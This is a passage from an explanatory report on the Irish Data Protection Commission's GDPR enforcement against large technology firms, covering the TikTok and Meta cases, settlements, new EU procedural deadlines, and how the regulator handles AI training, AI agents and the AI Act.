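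The court upheld the DPC's right to fine TikTok but left the amount for a further judgment, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. The Next Web's report that the court had upheld the €530 million fine therefore overstates the ruling. A separate ruling on the fines came on 30 June (Mulcahy (2026), in *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner [Administrative Fines]*). Two weeks later, Newman (2026), in *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court*, reported that the EU's Court of Justice would give guidance before the Irish court decided TikTok's appeal against the fine. The DPC has therefore won on the law, but its fine is unconfirmed and its order to stop the transfers is not in force for now.

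### Meta and a complaint from 2018

Meta went to court over a DPC decision that was still a draft. In 2018 a Facebook user asked for the personal data Meta held on him in "Hive", an internal data warehouse that its download tools did not cover. Meta refused and he complained. The DPC produced a preliminary draft decision in October 2025, more than seven years after the request. It proposed to find that Meta had broken the rules on giving people access to their data and letting them take it elsewhere, and to fine it up to €430 million. It also proposed an order covering Meta's general practices on access, as the Law Society of Ireland reported in *Meta's challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026).

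Meta sought judicial review of the draft in December. According to The Irish Times' *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine* (2026), Judge Siobhán Phelan rejected every ground on 21 May 2026 and held that an inquiry into one person's complaint can lead to orders affecting a company's general practices. Most complaints to the DPC come from individuals with a narrow grievance, so if Meta had won, the DPC would have needed a separate inquiry to help anyone else with the same problem.

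### Settling complaints instead of deciding them

Few individual complaints lead to a formal decision. The DPC closed 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, of which 163 (78%) ended in amicable resolution. It rejected or dismissed another 34 and issued formal decisions on six, none with a fine. ICCL has objected to the reliance on settlements for years. In 2023 it put the share of settlements at 83% and argued that they were unsuitable for repeat offenders, because a settlement leaves no finding that could count against the company next time.

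The DPC considers a settlement to be often the best result for the person complaining, particularly when the complaint comes from a misunderstanding or poses little risk. This view has some merit. The most common complaint the DPC receives is that an organisation has not answered a request for personal data, and the person who made the request may care more about getting the data than about a ruling.

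But in the Microsoft case about the suspended OneDrive account, the DPC issued a decision ordering the company to make clear to all its users when it deletes the data of closed accounts and how they can appeal. A private settlement would have helped only the person who complained. Settlements have also not cleared the backlog. The DPC received 315 valid cross-border complaints in 2025, over a hundred more than it closed, and had about 400 outstanding from all years.

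### A former Meta lobbyist as commissioner

The DPC has had three commissioners since October 2025, when Niamh Sweeney joined Des Hogan and Dale Sunderland. Sweeney had lobbied for Facebook and then WhatsApp for about six years. noyb and ICCL saw the appointment as proof that Ireland was too close to the industry, and ICCL complained to the European Commission. The Irish government answered that Sweeney had been selected through an open competition run by the state's recruitment service. The European Commission said that appointing regulators was a matter for member states.

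Regulators do need people who know how these companies work, and Sweeney is one of three commissioners. All three decided to fine Google €403 million, but that is only mildly reassuring because Sweeney never worked for Google. The Hive case will be a better test because it concerns a refusal by Facebook in 2018, when Sweeney worked there. Any final decision will show whether Sweeney took part and how the fine compares with the proposed €430 million.

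### New deadlines from 2027

The EU has responded to the delays with Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which adds procedural rules for cross-border GDPR cases and applies from 2 April 2027. The lead authority will have 12 months to produce a draft decision in simple cases and 15 months in others, with up to 12 more for the most complex.

The lead authority will also have to send the other regulators a summary of the key issues early in an inquiry, so they can argue about its scope before the lead authority has spent years on it. Such a step might have avoided the dispute over Meta's use of sensitive data. The regulation sets common rules on which complaints regulators must accept and when the parties can see the preliminary findings and respond. It also makes early settlement part of EU law. A regulator can close a complaint about a right such as access once the company has fixed the problem, unless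 the complainant objects in time.

The deadlines would be a large change for the Irish regulator. The TikTok inquiry, the fastest of the five, took about 41 months to reach a draft decision, while even the extended limit is 27. noyb nevertheless opposed the regulation during the negotiations. It thought the deadlines were too long compared with those in many national procedures, the rules were too complicated, and companies had stronger procedural rights than complainants.

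The regulation also does not change the main establishment test, so companies based in Ireland will keep the DPC as their lead authority however it performs. Its deadlines apply only until the regulators reach a decision, and neither the regulation nor Irish law sets a date by which a court must confirm a fine. LinkedIn's appeal has already lasted longer than the 15 months that the regulation will normally allow for an entire investigation.

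## 2024 to 2026: what the record means for the regulation of AI

The GDPR applies to AI whenever a company uses personal data to build or run it. The text that developers use to train a chatbot contains names, opinions and life histories people have posted online, and what users type into it can also be personal data. The DPC was already the lead regulator for Google, Meta, Microsoft and X, so it also leads on their AI. In February 2024 it became the lead regulator for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

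### OpenAI's move to Dublin

OpenAI had no office in the EU when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so every national regulator was free to act against it. Italy's regulator, the Garante, moved fastest. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a ChatGPT data breach, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April and ordered changes. Within weeks OpenAI had introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

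OpenAI had set up an Irish company six days before the ban. It later made that company the controller for its European users' data (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI shifts EU data processing to its Dublin office*, 2024), and on 15 February 2024 the DPC formally recognised the company as OpenAI's EU establishment. Regulators elsewhere then began sending their OpenAI cases to Dublin. In May 2024 the Austrian regulator told noyb that it would send noyb's complaint there too if it could not settle the matter (noyb, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*). A complaint made in the Netherlands in October 2023 reached Dublin in April 2024, and the DPC recorded an amicable resolution thirteen months later (Data Protection Commission, 2025).

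The Garante sent Dublin the breaches it thought were continuing but kept those it considered finished, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for them. The finished breaches included training models without an adequate legal basis and failing to report the data breach. On 18 March 2026 Rome's civil court, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), annulled the whole decision without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. The judge relied on a 2019 Board opinion, under which a pending case passes to the lead authority if the company acquires a main establishment before a regulator has issued its final decision. The judge also thought the distinction between continuing and finished breaches unworkable, because a court would have to examine the breaches before it knew which regulator was competent.

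Italy's regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI more than eight months after the DPC had become the company's lead regulator, whereas the French regulator had fined Google a day before the DPC became Google's lead regulator.

Lawyers disagree about what happens to the Italian allegations now. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), presumes that the DPC will deal with them. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, doubts that it can. If the DPC's authority comes from OpenAI's Irish office, it may not cover conduct that ended before that office existed, and then no regulator could punish that conduct. The article gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that about a dozen regulators are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. On the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could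 end all their cases by opening an EU establishment before they reach a decision.

Under the Board's opinion, a transferred case continues before the new lead authority, which supports the first view. But the opinion is guidance, and the scholars think the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question. The annulment removed the only final GDPR decision in Europe on the launch of ChatGPT.

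### Training on users' posts

In June 2024 Meta planned to train its language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. The DPC persuaded it to pause these plans in the EU, and the pause lasted almost a year. During the pause, the DPC asked the Board how the GDPR applies to AI models.

The Board replied in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024. It said a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if people's data is very unlikely to be extracted from it. Regulators must judge this case by case. A company may be able to train a model on the basis of legitimate interests instead of consent, if the training is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh its purpose. If a company has trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine it or, in serious cases, order it to delete the model. The opinion gave regulators a common approach, but the Board did not rule on any company's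 training.

Meta resumed its plans in May 2025. It gave users clearer notices and a better way to object, removed identifying details from the data and filtered the models' output. The Cross-Border Data Forum article, which is otherwise critical of Europe's record on AI enforcement, says these conditions "bore little resemblance to its original proposal". Meta still did not ask for consent, and used people's public posts unless they objected.

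LinkedIn told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2025 that it planned to start training its own models on European members' data that November, according to the commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025). After the DPC raised concerns, LinkedIn reduced the amount of data, excluded users under 18 and added filters for sensitive information. The company also had to report within five months on how well these measures worked, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI training* (2025).

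According to McCann FitzGerald's summary of the DPC's 2025 annual report, the regulator "has not yet approved or found compliant" the processing by Meta or LinkedIn for AI training. The companies therefore cannot present their talks with the DPC as legal clearance, and the DPC remains free to investigate them. But both were able to go ahead while the main legal question was open. If the DPC later finds the training unlawful, the companies will already have built the models, and removing one person's data from a finished model is difficult.

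Between 7 May and 1 August 2024, X used European users' public posts to train Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In August the DPC asked the High Court for an urgent order, and X agreed to suspend its use of those posts, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). No lead authority had used such a power before. X made the commitment permanent on 4 September, and the Data Protection Commission (2024) announced the end of the case, which had taken less than four weeks.

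### AI inquiries without decisions

Formal inquiries into AI have been much slower. In September 2024 the DPC opened one into whether Google should have assessed the risks to people's data before developing PaLM 2, a language model that Google was already replacing with Gemini. In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) announced an inquiry into whether X had trained Grok on public posts lawfully and transparently. It opened another in February 2026, after X users had made sexualised images of real people, including children, with Grok.

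None of these inquiries appears to have ended in a decision by early December 2026. The Data Protection Commission's timeline for 2025 lists a final decision on facial matching for Ireland's Public Services Card, but none on training AI models. The DPC's large fine in 2026 concerned Google's use of location data. If the PaLM 2 inquiry takes as long as the average inquiry behind the DPC's five most recent large fines, the decision will come in 2030.

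The absence of decisions also affects companies that are not under investigation. A formal decision sets out findings that other companies can follow and courts can review. Until the DPC issues one, developers must infer what is allowed from the Board's opinion and the changes the DPC has obtained from their competitors.

### Changing products before launch

The DPC does most of its AI work through supervision, its consultation with companies outside any formal inquiry. Between 2021 and 2025, it discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, according to a summary the Data Protection Commission (2026) published in September. Across all technologies, the DPC had 298 supervision engagements with multinational technology companies in 2025, out of 1,222 in total, according to *A Record Breaking Year*, a summary by the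 law firm William Fry.

Companies voluntarily show the Data Protection Commission (DPC) their plans and risk assessments, and the DPC usually responds with recommendations. The DPC's report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) compares this to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies develop products under a regulator's supervision. In 2025 OpenAI consulted the DPC about ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and the DPC reviewed its risk assessment before the EU launch.

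The DPC says its supervision has brought "significant improvements" in areas such as transparency and the protection of children. The changes at Meta and LinkedIn support this, but the DPC is assessing its own work, and 180 is the number of products it discussed, not the number that companies changed. The DPC's list also includes DeepSeek, but the Italian regulator went further and banned that service.

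The DPC's most striking result from supervision concerns AI agents. An agent connected to a person's email or messages can read what other people have written to that person, and those people may not know that the agent exists. The DPC reported in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) that several companies had planned to train their models on data that agents extracted from private messages. After talks over "recent weeks", the companies promised not to. The DPC said that such training breaks the GDPR, a much firmer position than it has taken on training on public posts.

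A formal inquiry could hardly have produced that result so quickly. But the DPC didn't name the companies, so it is hard for outsiders to check whether they keep their promises. Only some of them have committed not to train on especially sensitive data, such as health records, and talks on that continue.

The DPC intervened at X only after training had begun. In November 2026 X confirmed that it had stopped training its models on information about other people collected by its agent, Grok Bot, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which cites POLITICO. This was the DPC's fourth intervention over Grok in little more than two years, after a 2024 court case and two inquiries. X's promise in the court case covered only one set of posts, so the DPC has had to deal with each new use of data separately.

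The DPC expects more cases about agents, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*.

### Who enforces the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI much as EU law regulates products such as toys and medical devices, by requiring companies to meet safety and transparency standards. Unlike the GDPR, it has no one-stop-shop, so a company with its EU base in Dublin does not have an Irish authority as its lead regulator for the whole EU.

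The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, the large models behind services such as ChatGPT and Gemini, through its AI Office. Developers must document these models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

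National authorities oversee most other uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. They can act against a system on their own market wherever its maker is based. If the problem extends beyond one country, the authority must notify the European Commission and the other member states, which normally have three months to object to its measures. The Commission settles any dispute. A German authority that thinks recruitment software is unlawful therefore does not have to wait for a draft decision from Dublin.

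Amendments in 2026 gave the European Commission's AI Office more control over systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, also put the office in charge of AI built into the largest online platforms. The amendments delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. A new ban on "nudification" tools, which make sexualised images of real people, took effect in the first week of December 2026.

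The European Commission justified the AI changes mainly as avoiding fragmented supervision. That argument would hold even if the DPC had an excellent record, so the changes are weak evidence that lawmakers were reacting to Ireland. The link is more direct elsewhere. In December 2021 Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, warned that any reform would move towards centralisation if GDPR enforcement did not become effective. The following year the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, which gave the Commission the main role in supervising the largest platforms.

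Centralisation does not guarantee faster or tougher enforcement. The European Commission is itself investigating X over Grok's images under the Digital Services Act. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) reports that users made and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, and asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has.

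Ireland has divided its own duties under the AI Act among 15 authorities, including the Central Bank, the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, the medicines regulator and the DPC. The existing regulator of a sector therefore generally handles AI in it. The government plans for a new AI Office of Ireland to coordinate the authorities and act as the contact point for Brussels. It published the outline of the necessary law, the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill, in February 2026. The office will matter most where a product falls under several authorities, such as a recruitment tool, which can raise questions of both employment law and privacy.

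The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so the DPC is still the lead regulator in deciding whether Meta may train a model on users' posts. The European Commission checks whether Meta has documented the model and dealt with its risks.

### What critics and defenders expect

Defenders of the Irish approach expect early consultation to work better for AI than long investigations, because companies change their products every few months. They can point to Meta's revised plans and the promises about private messages. They can also argue that the AI Act leaves Ireland less room to be lenient, since the European Commission supervises the most powerful models and other countries can act against AI systems in their own markets.

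Companies have good reason to cooperate when a regulator can stop or delay their product, as Italy did with ChatGPT and the DPC did with Grok in 2024. But they have less reason to follow a recommendation if they expect any inquiry to take years and the courts to delay payment of any fine. The AI Act also does not reduce the DPC's discretion over personal data, which is at the centre of the disputes about AI training.

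Critics expect the delays and deference of earlier privacy cases to continue. The unfinished inquiries into Google and X support their expectation of delay. The evidence of deference is mixed. The DPC took X to court within months of the training and told companies plainly that they could not train on private messages, but it let Meta and LinkedIn proceed without deciding whether their training was lawful.

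Johnny Ryan of ICCL wants Ireland not only to reform its regulator but also to recuse itself from EU digital legislation. The argument for recusal is that the Irish state depends on taxes from technology companies. It is more urgent because Ireland has held the presidency of the Council of the EU since July 2026, and the country with the presidency chairs most negotiations between the national governments and represents them in talks with the European Parliament. But every government has industries to protect, and recusal would leave Irish citizens without a government to represent them in negotiations on laws that bind them. The DPC would also still regulate the same companies under the GDPR.
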